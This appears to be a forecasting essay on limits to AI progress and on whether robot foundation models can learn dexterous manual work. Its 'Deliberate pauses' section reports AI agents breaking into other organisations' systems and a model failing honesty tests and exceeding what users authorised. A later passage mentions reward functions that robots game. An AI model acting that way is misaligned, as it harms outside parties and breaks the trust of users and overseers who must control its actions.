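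If reasoning training doesn't carry over well enough from checkable tasks to other work, AI progress could eventually stall for economic reasons. Suppose AI makes coding ten times faster, but coding is only half of an engineer's job. The whole job still takes 55% of the original time, so the engineer's output less than doubles. In this scenario, once AI has automated the checkable tasks, revenue stops growing, free models catch up with paid ones, and developers struggle to fund the next round of research. AI would stall at a much higher level than in 2025, with excellent tools for well-defined problems and people still doing the rest.

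### Too little data

Developers could also run out of good text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that training datasets had recently grown 2.7-fold a year, much faster than people write. According to the report, high-quality human text will probably become scarce, but this is unlikely to stop progress before 2030 because developers can turn to images, video and AI-generated data.

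AI-made data is useful for training when a computer can check it. For example, a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. A shortage of human-written text would therefore do the most damage in areas where computers can't check the answers, which are also the areas where reasoning training is weakest. Some skills may also need years of records from real workplaces, and training data for robots is scarce too.

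### Too few chips and too little power

For several years, production of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production as a whole because factories shifted capacity to them from mobile phone chips. That can't continue for long. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips, and 80,000 Hours says they already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, supply could grow only as fast as TSMC built new plants. To print circuits, those plants need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

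80,000 Hours estimates that ASML, even at full capacity, might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3), compared with three to five recently.

How much this would slow AI depends on algorithms. Compute grows ninefold in two years if it triples annually, but takes almost five years to do so if it grows 1.56-fold annually. If algorithms also keep tripling the effectiveness of compute every year, effective compute takes just under three years to grow as much as it used to in two. These results fit 80,000 Hours' own estimate that two years of progress would take three to five, which is a marked slowdown but not a stall.

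Epoch AI was more optimistic in 2025. It thought training compute could feasibly grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030, which would give the largest models about 1,000 times the compute of 2025's largest. But its figures imply that this pace can't last much longer than that. A frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips, and Epoch expected the total capacity of those chips to grow only 2.3-fold a year. The share needed for one run would therefore roughly double each year, reaching 80% after five years and exceeding the total supply in the sixth.

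Other estimates are lower. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch researchers Sevilla and Edelman expected this growth to slow to between 2.5 and three times a year. Part of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, and developers have little reason to extend runs beyond a few months because better chips and algorithms keep arriving and customers are waiting. At threefold annual growth, a 1,000-fold increase takes more than six years instead of about four and a half. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours also put growth in total AI compute at threefold a year and expected it to slow after 2028.

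Electricity could become scarce around the same time. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40%. Building that many power plants takes time, skilled workers and permits. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could afford to pay two or three times the usual price. Epoch AI also expects them to spread large jobs over several data centres, which reduces the load in any one place.

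A war over Taiwan could slow AI progress much more abruptly, because it would probably destroy most of TSMC's plants. In February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. Developers could still use the chips they already had, and 80,000 Hours thinks new plants elsewhere could restore some supply within a couple of years.

### Why investment can't keep growing like this past about 2030

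Epoch AI projects that the hardware for the largest training run of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of the US economy in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, companies are already building computer clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028, and another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars.

AI investment can't grow faster than revenue forever, so sustaining its growth would require much more revenue. 80,000 Hours puts frontier developers' revenue at about $100 billion a year and says it has more than tripled annually. If it tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion, almost a tenth of today's world economy, in a little over four years, and $30 trillion a year later. Revenue can't keep tripling for long after that unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

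The supply of researchers is also limited. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and the field needs more people over time because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. If growth in compute and researchers both slowed sharply, 80,000 Hours estimates that two years of progress would take five to seven years. It expects a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden halt.

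Investors could lose patience earlier, but they hadn't done so by late 2026. Anthropic went public in November in what Newsroom America called a "blockbuster" offering. OpenAI postponed its own listing until 2027 but was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Investors paying these prices expect years of rapid growth, so disappointing results could still cause a crash.

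### Could AI research its way past these limits?

A slowdown around 2030 might not happen if AI can do enough of the research itself. METR looked for early signs of this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It also saw no major limit on algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

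Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for predicting a stall. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

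The speed-up may have other explanations. METR acknowledges that its comparison period may have been unusually slow and that its index, which uses easily checked tasks, may exaggerate the gains. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If Imas and Garicano are right, AI progress still depends heavily on investment, and a financial crash would do more damage than METR's figures suggest.

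### Deliberate pauses

Developers paused some training in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which includes reasoning training, for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg reported on 17 November that this training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

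OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional work.

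So the pauses delayed progress by weeks or months, far too little to count as a stall. They also affected public access more than the development of frontier models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If developers kept their best models private for years, a factory manager might think AI had stalled even though those models were still improving.

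A longer pause would need rivals to stop together, because a company that stops alone risks losing its customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Even a slowdown they all agreed on would fall well short of a stall. The 2026 pauses showed that a serious accident can make a leading developer stop training within days, so a much worse one might win support for a longer halt.

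## Can robots learn manual work as language models learned text?

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the web. Nobody kept a comparable record of hand movements, so robot developers have to create much of their training data themselves. Some roboticists expect this shortage to keep robots simple for many years. Others think a robot foundation model that has learned enough tasks will need little new data to learn each additional one. If they are right, robots could become adaptive even if frontier AI stalls.

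### How a robot foundation model learns

Training usually starts with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Often there are two copies of the robot, and the person moves one by hand while the other follows. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a September 2025 blog post by the roboticist Benjie Holson, describes how developers record a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times this way. Each recording combines camera images with the position of every joint. A neural network then learns to predict the recorded movements from the images.

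A network trained on only one task can do only that task, so developers of foundation models pretrain them on many tasks and several kinds of robot. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe one such model from their employer, Physical Intelligence. They started with Gemma 3, a network of four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that had already learned to connect images with text. They added 860 million parameters for producing movements and trained the result on robot data.

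That data was deliberately mixed and included failed attempts, runs by earlier models, videos of people doing tasks and material from the web. Mixed data can make a robot worse, because a network that imitates everything tends to average different ways of doing a job. If half the demonstrators reach around a box to the left and half to the right, the average path runs into the box. Ai and colleagues avoided this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. An operator can then ask the trained model for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes.

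After pretraining, developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of one task. Physical Intelligence compares this to the training that language models receive after pretraining.

A robot that only imitates can't be expected to do better than the person who controlled it. Reinforcement learning, which is also used to train language models to reason, could overcome that limit by letting the robot learn from its own practice. Physical Intelligence used this method in its π*0.6 model in November 2025 to raise both success rates and working speed. But practice is slower for robots than for coding models, which can make thousands of attempts at once on computer chips. A real robot makes one attempt at a time, and somebody may have to put the parts back in the bin afterwards.

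### One grasp, from image to motor command

Suppose a robot running a model like π0.7 has to take a bracket out of the bin at the suspension plant. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. Cameras above the bin and on the robot's wrist take pictures, and sensors in the arm measure the angle of each joint.
2. The model receives these along with an instruction, such as "pick up the bracket". A second network, based on an image generator, can add a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later, with the gripper closed around the bracket.
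3. The vision part of the model compresses the current and recent images into tokens, the same kind of numerical code that language models use for pieces of words. The four-billion-parameter network combines them with the instruction.
4. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts with random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible movement. The result is an action chunk, a short series of positions for the joints or the gripper.
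5. The motors carry out the first part of the chunk. Then the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

An earlier model, π0, could send up to 50 commands a second, so a one-second reach might take 50 commands. The random start in step 4 helps with the problem of averages. If a bracket can be held well in several ways, different random numbers can lead to different grasps, but each run should settle on one.

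In the notation that Ai and colleagues use, training searches for the network π that maximises the average of

log π(aₜ … aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ … oₜ, C).

Here a stands for the commands over the next h time steps, o for the images and joint positions over the last k steps, and C for the instruction and labels. In words, the recorded movement should be as likely as possible given what came before it. (The method in step 4, called flow matching, optimises an approximation of this quantity.)

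None of these inputs measures touch. If the bracket starts to slip, the model can correct the grip only after the slip shows up in an image or in the joint positions.

### A gap of 100,000 years

The best-known argument that robots lack data comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

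The 100,000-year figure is better as a measure of the data shortage than as a forecast, because collection would take that long only if it never sped up. If developers collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount annually, they would reach 100,000 years of data in 17 years, or in six if they increased it tenfold annually. Robots may also need less data than Goldberg's comparison implies, since models like π0.7 start from a network that has already learned from text and images. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that the public and investors will wait long enough.

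Goldberg finds problems with each shortcut. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Dancing is easier to train because "the floor doesn't do anything," the head of one robot company told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 fit this pattern. One robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than the human world record. The best time a year earlier had been over 20 seconds. But according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026), the humanoids struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

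Video from the web is another possible source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of footage, much of which shows people cooking, folding or stacking things. But it is hard to recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from flat video, and he doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Factory robots that work around the clock could also supply data, but their owners save little of it, and a million recordings of the same weld would teach a model very little about anything else.

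Goldberg proposes starting with jobs in which the objects vary but the task doesn't. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has robots that sort packages, and people step in a few times an hour when a robot drops one. In four years the robots sorted more than 100 million packages and produced 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. Ambi uses that data to improve its robots and to teach them related skills, such as stacking. These robots combine learned models with conventional engineering, in which people write out the geometry and physics.

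Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but the approach doesn't depend on a breakthrough. Progress would be slow, though, because each skill has to earn money before it produces the data for the next. In a January interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg discussed the same shortage and held to his argument.

### Can cameras replace touch?

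Rodney Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. He has built robots since the 1970s, and his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he bases his argument on speech recognition, image labelling and language models, three fields in which learning from large datasets succeeded.

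In each of them, he says, engineers had already worked out how to prepare the raw signal. Speech systems use sound processing that telephone engineers developed to keep what a listener needs. Image systems have a built-in structure modelled on the animal visual cortex, and language models split text into tokens. People have no similar tradition of recording, storing or playing back touch. A system that learns only from video therefore never receives the information people get through their fingers.

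A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing, because reinforcement learning usually produces a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks acknowledges that he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, since he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots.

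Three months after the essay appeared, Physical Intelligence published results that weaken part of the argument. Its robots put a key in a lock and spread peanut butter on bread. Holson had expected both tasks to need some sense of force, but he learned on a visit that the robots had no force sensors. He explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a camera close to the fingers lets a model estimate force from how things bend. The model learns to match images of the knife dipping and the bread squashing with the right movements.

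So cameras can do more than either man expected in September 2025. But the robots were slow, and the match experiment suggests a possible reason. The woman with numb fingertips took about 28 seconds to light her match, even though she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles. Perhaps a lack of touch mostly makes robots slower and less reliable. If so, they could do many jobs that Brooks thinks are out of reach, but few of them at the speed of a production line. When a bracket goes into its hole, the camera also can't see the bending that would reveal the force.

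Brooks was writing about humanoids that could replace people at any manual job, which is closer to a general robot operator than to an adaptive robot. A factory could install a force sensor for one difficult fit without reproducing the human hand.

### What robot scaling laws promise

Roboticists have looked for scaling laws like the one that links a language model's error to its training compute. According to *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study of how robots handle new objects and rooms found that performance in unfamiliar places follows a power law in the number of different objects and places used in training. Variety mattered far more than extra demonstrations in the same setting. A team recording 1,000 demonstrations would therefore do better to record a few in each of many rooms than all 1,000 in one laboratory.

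Pooling data from different robots also helps. Xu and colleagues cite Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets from many laboratories, as evidence that skills can transfer from one robot to another. They also describe RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that learned from web data and robot recordings together. RT-2 could follow new and abstract instructions, but its physical skill remained limited by the movements in its robot data. Web data can help a robot identify the object a person means without giving it the skill to pick that object up.

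Research on training robots with human video has grown quickly. A survey, *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), describes one line of robot models whose developers increased the pretraining data from 0.8 million to 38 million videos. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robots became better at learning from videos of people as its models grew. If that result holds up, some of the 35,000 years of video on YouTube might be useful after all. But the survey also notes that nobody can collect data for every task, that the right balance between tasks is hard to find, and that more data doesn't consistently improve results.

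How researchers score a test also affects how good a robot looks. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), a study of how data on more kinds of object improves robots, tests them only on objects and in places absent from training, which is the right condition for this question. It gives points for each of two or three stages of a task, so a robot that grasps a cup and then drops it still earns some credit. Partial scores help researchers compare methods from a small number of trials, but a factory has little use for a partly fitted bracket.

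### The price of precision

Xu and colleagues studied precision instead of variety. They trained a simulated arm to put a square peg into a square hole, and narrowed the gap between them from 10 mm to 4 mm. They also tested stacking and ball rolling, with more than 100 training runs in all. The peg demonstrations came from a scripted program that could read the exact position of every object.

For a given clearance P, the number of demonstrations N needed to reach a chosen success rate followed

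log N = m / (P − c) + n.

The constants m and n come from fitting the data. The important constant is c, the finest precision the system can reach however much data it has. For the peg, c was 2.35 mm. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows much faster than exponentially. The table uses the formula with the published constants, which match the underlying results if the logarithm is to base 2.

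| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolations far beyond anything Xu and colleagues trained on, and each combination of clearance and data size had only one training run. The trend is still discouraging for assembly work, where gaps are often well under a millimetre. Improving reliability also takes more data as the fit gets tighter. Ten times more data removed about 80% of the failures with a 10 mm clearance, but only about 35% with 4 mm.

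But c depends on the setup. It fell when Xu and colleagues added a wrist camera or used a better program to give the demonstrations, and a touch sensor might lower it further. They also kept the learning method fixed, so their law describes only imitation and doesn't show how many demonstrations a robot could save by practising with reinforcement learning. A conventionally programmed arm can achieve high precision with no demonstrations. For the suspension plant, a mixture might work best, with a learned model to pick the bracket out of the bin and an engineered routine to push it into place. That robot would still need an engineer for each new part, so it would count as simple.

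### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 Holson set a public test of robot dexterity because he was tired of seeing robots box when people wanted them to do chores. He filmed himself doing 15 household tasks and offered medals to the first robots that could do them. Entries had to show a general-purpose robot working on its own, in uncut video at normal speed. Robots could take up to ten times as long as he did.

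Holson thought roboticists would need new techniques. Judging from videos, he estimated that robots at the time were precise to about 1 to 3 cm, although he noted that one company, Generalist, had shown finer work. He expected robots to manage some bronze tasks within a month or two and the hardest in a year or more. He guessed that they would be able to hang up the dress shirt in three to ten years.

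On 22 December 2025, about three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented robots doing ten of the 15. The table marks these ten "Yes."

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob: no | Push open a self-closing door with a lever: no | Pull open a self-closing door with a lever: yes |
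| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: yes | Turn a sock inside out: yes | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out: no |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: yes | Make a peanut butter sandwich: yes | Use a key: yes |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: no | Use a dog poop bag: yes | Peel an orange by hand: no |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge: yes | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: yes | Wash a greasy pan: yes |

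Other teams had completed two of the remaining tasks. IHMC Robotics got a robot through the round-knob door in 18 seconds in October, and Sunday Robotics had a robot roll the socks. Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks, which matches the company's results only if peeling an orange is included. The company's robot broke the rules by using a tool to peel it, and the company doesn't count that task. The company also changed the key task slightly by having its robot pick the key up from a table. Holson had asked for the key to be dropped into the robot's hand, and he lists a one-handed version of the task as unclaimed.

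The company fine-tuned its existing model separately for each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The sock task used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. Understanding AI reports that the robots were four to ten times slower than a person at almost all the tasks.

A robot can earn a medal with one video of a successful attempt. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has about a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, so a medal shows that a task is possible but is weak evidence of reliability. Physical Intelligence admits that its robots were often inconsistent and says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate.

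The most informative result came from a standard vision-language model that Physical Intelligence fine-tuned for comparison, with no pretraining on robot data. It failed at every task and got only 9% of the way through on average. Skills from other tasks must have helped the main model a great deal, because eight or nine hours of examples were far from enough without them. The company ran this experiment itself, but Holson chose the tasks, so the result is harder to dismiss as a demonstration built around a model's strengths.

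A Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed faster results in April 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), its robot peeled an orange without tools, which Physical Intelligence's gripper couldn't do. BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* lists times of 1 minute 47 seconds for the orange, 49 seconds for the key and 1 minute 4 seconds for the sock, and says the robot trained on 120 sock examples instead of 176. These are a company's claims in trade reports, and we can't infer from quick times how often the robot failed. But if the orange result is right, a different hand removed one of the limits within four months.

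### The second list

In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, after they had finished nearly all of the first list about 15 months sooner than he expected.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg sunny-side up and plate it | Separate the yolk |
| Tools | Clean up ketchup without leaving residue | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
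| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand | Deal, sort and lay down a poker hand |
| Full body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

Several of these tasks, such as the egg and the hammer, need speed, so a robot can't make up for poor touch by moving slowly. Others need strength or a long series of steps. The ketchup task is a response to readers who thought the robots in the first round had waved a sponge about without cleaning much.

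More than seven months later, just after the Beijing games, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks on the second list. Robots had done most of the first list in half that time. Perhaps companies put less effort into the second list because repeating the achievement would bring less publicity. But the difference also fits the view that the first list happened to suit slow, camera-guided robots better than Holson had realised.

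Robots also struggle with long tasks. The trash and fried-egg tasks count as long for a robot, although neither took Holson more than five minutes. Physical Intelligence's newest model can keep track of up to 15 minutes of its own actions by turning earlier observations into text, according to Understanding AI. Many factory jobs repeat a short cycle, so this limit matters less for them than for kitchen work.

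### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

The Olympics tested whether robots could learn a task, but not whether they could then do it somewhere new. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He said each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times more data. If so, the eight hours for one sock would become 80 hours for many socks and 800 for many socks in many rooms.

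Whether robots stay simple depends largely on whether developers must repeat that data collection for every task. If a model has already learned from thousands of other jobs how lighting and clutter change a picture, it might need only eight hours of sock data to turn socks inside out anywhere. If it hasn't, each task becomes a separate project, and most factory jobs won't be worth the expense. Supporters of scaling expect the first outcome, and Physical Intelligence's comparison with the untrained model is evidence for it. But that comparison used familiar conditions, so it shows that experience transfers to new tasks, not that the new skill still works in a different room.

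Physical Intelligence claimed progress on changes of room in April 2025 with π0.5, a model for mobile robots that clean up in places outside their training data. A year later, Ai and colleagues made broader claims for π0.7:

- It follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that it has no training data for.
- It can fold laundry and use an espresso machine without fine-tuning for either task.
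- It folded a T-shirt with a robot for which the training data contained no laundry at all, and did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot.
- With a person giving spoken-style instructions step by step, it put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained to do.

These results are the strongest evidence that training a robot on some tasks reduces the training it needs for others, but they come from the company that sells the model. The T-shirt comparison sets a modest standard, because even an expert is clumsy when first controlling an unfamiliar robot, and a person folding by hand would be much quicker. The robot needed a human coach at first to use the air fryer, though the company says it can use the coaching to train the model to produce its own instructions. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models often struggled even with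 tasks from their own training data unless developers fine-tuned them.

Outsiders have tried some of these models. In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, the Penn PAL Lab at the University of Pennsylvania tested a publicly released version of Physical Intelligence's π0 by asking it to fold a newspaper in a workspace it had never encountered. The researchers found it easy to install and were largely impressed, so the model can cope with new places at least somewhat outside the company's own videos. The test was easier because this version had already been fine-tuned for the lab's type of arm and camera arrangement.

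Commercial robots can be much less flexible than the best laboratory models. In May 2026 a journalist from Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It needed about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. It was a simple robot, because Galbot had to train it to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked.

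I think the tests on unseen objects and rooms support the view that scaling helps robots handle variety. Robots trained on many tasks transfer some useful skills to new ones, so a forecast that every new object will always need its own large dataset already looks too pessimistic. The 2025 survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* still lists data and generalisation as central obstacles, and results since then have reduced them without removing them.

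The sceptics have the better evidence on precision and reliability. The published success rate on Holson's tasks was about half, in conditions the robots had trained for, and Xu and colleagues found that improving tight fits with data alone becomes very expensive. Staff at Physical Intelligence argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots have been held back by a lack of intelligence rather than by their hardware. Their success without force sensors supports this view for household chores, where a gap of a centimetre often does no harm. It suggests that the suspension plant would get a robot that can pick brackets from an untidy bin, including brackets from a new supplier, sooner than one that can feel its way through a jammed fit.

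## Would more capable AI get robots past their limits?

Much of the work of improving a robot is desk work, such as writing its software, setting up its practice sessions and studying recordings of its failures. If AI takes over these tasks, robots might improve quickly even though language models can't do physical work. Anyone who forecasts that robots will stay simple while digital AI keeps advancing therefore has to explain why that help wouldn't be enough. In tests so far, AI has greatly sped up the software work but has helped less with the parts that need a real robot.

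### Planning above the movement model

Developers can pair the robot foundation model that controls movement with a second model that chooses the steps of a longer job and detects when one has gone wrong. They call this embodied reasoning. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, processes live video and sends each step to a separate movement model. It can trigger a retry of a failed step without restarting the job.

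*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two tests of how well the model tracks progress through a task. In one, the model sorted video frames into five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, and got 57.4% right. In the other, it had to find the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. These are Google's own figures. A one-second error hardly matters when a robot ties a trash bag, but an arm that pushes on a jammed bracket for an extra second might bend it.

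ER 2 also beat its predecessor at directing a real robot's movement model, a simulated one and a person operating a robot remotely. The result with the human operator suggests that planning improved separately from movement. But a planner can only use movements that the movement model can make. If that model can't free a jammed bracket, the planner can try again or call a worker.

Some factory jobs need little movement. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) added gauge reading to the previous version after working with the robot maker Boston Dynamics. A robot that walks around a plant checking pressure gauges could benefit from better AI without becoming more dexterous.

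### Writing the robot's code

AI can also write the program that controls a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic gave eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team followed bad advice from the web on that step and eventually needed a hint.

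The experiment had only one team in each condition. All the participants normally used Claude at work, so losing it may have slowed the team without it. In a follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands but gave no other help.

| | Time for the four tasks both human teams completed |
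|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but controlled its pushes poorly. People fetched the ball with a handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it automatically, so the robot was physically capable of the task. None of the tasks required the model to develop low-level control, such as control of the legs.

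In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested control of robot arms more systematically. They asked 12 language models to write programs for seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube and inserting a peg, and ran 100 trials of each task in each condition. Seven of the researchers wrote and debugged programs with the same tools, and these programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials on average. No model matched that on its first try. The models did worse when the researchers replaced ready-made commands with the basic ones they were built from, such as calculating joint angles. So some of the apparent skill of earlier AI-written programs came from the people who built the commands.

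The first-try comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the people could debug their programs. Fu and colleagues then built an agent that ran its program, read a description of what had changed in the scene and revised the code. It also used a library of functions from earlier successes and compared several drafts at each step. With only the basic commands, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. In a separate simulation, it picked up a radio in 56% of 25 attempts, against 36% for a human-written program. It did better because it moved the robot for a better view when it lost sight of the radio.

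The agent also handled new instructions better than Physical Intelligence's π0.5. When Fu and colleagues changed which object the robot had to handle, π0.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time, while the agent succeeded 14% to 18% of the time. When they only swapped the objects' positions, π0.5 did better on two of three sets of tasks. Neither would be usable on a production line at these rates, but their different weaknesses suggest that combining them could work better than using either alone.

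Language models are also slow. *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, a paper from September 2026, identifies speed as the main difficulty when a model must choose every small movement of an arm. It proposes that agents write and validate tools in advance, so that the model only chooses which complete motion to run next. A factory could go further and have an agent write one program that the arm repeats all day without using a language model.

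### Practice in simulation

Some skills are too hard to program by hand, so engineers let the robot practise with reinforcement learning. This requires a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt. For the bracket, it might give points for moving towards the hole and subtract points for pushing too hard. Writing a good reward function takes a lot of trial and error, and a bad one can teach the robot to collect points without doing the job.

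In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions, 16 at a time, and trained a simulated robot with each. GPT-4 then read a summary of the results and revised the best function. Five rounds from each of five fresh starts gave 400 candidates per task. Across 29 tasks and ten types of robot, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. Ma and colleagues also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen.

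Eureka needed a human-made measure of success for each task. LEARN-Opt, a 2025 successor, works out its own measure from a written description. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that LEARN-Opt's average candidate reward function fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one. In simulation, those failures use only computer time, but hundreds of failed training runs on a real arm would take months and wear it out.

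Besides the reward, someone has to decide what the robot senses, which movements it can make and when an attempt ends, and a small mistake in any of these can ruin the training. According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), experts must repeat the whole setup whenever the task, robot or setting changes. That repeated work keeps a robot simple. The paper presents a group of AI agents that do the setup from a plain-language request. If such agents became reliable, a factory could retrain a simple robot for each new product without hiring an engineer.

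The simulation also has to be accurate enough for the skill to work on a real robot, and agents can help with that too. *RESET* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a scene in simulation from one real demonstration and checks the copy against that demonstration before practice begins. The real robot runs only the finished program, which saves hours of wear.

### Agents that run experiments on real robots

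The best test of AI as a robotics researcher is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley. The team, which included Ken Goldberg, who had described the 100,000-year data gap, connected coding agents to as many as eight two-armed robots. People first supplied a few minutes of successful and failed attempts at each task, and gave feedback while the agents wrote programs to reset the scene and judge the result. The agents then worked alone, reading papers, changing the training code, running the robots and sharing their best ideas with one another.

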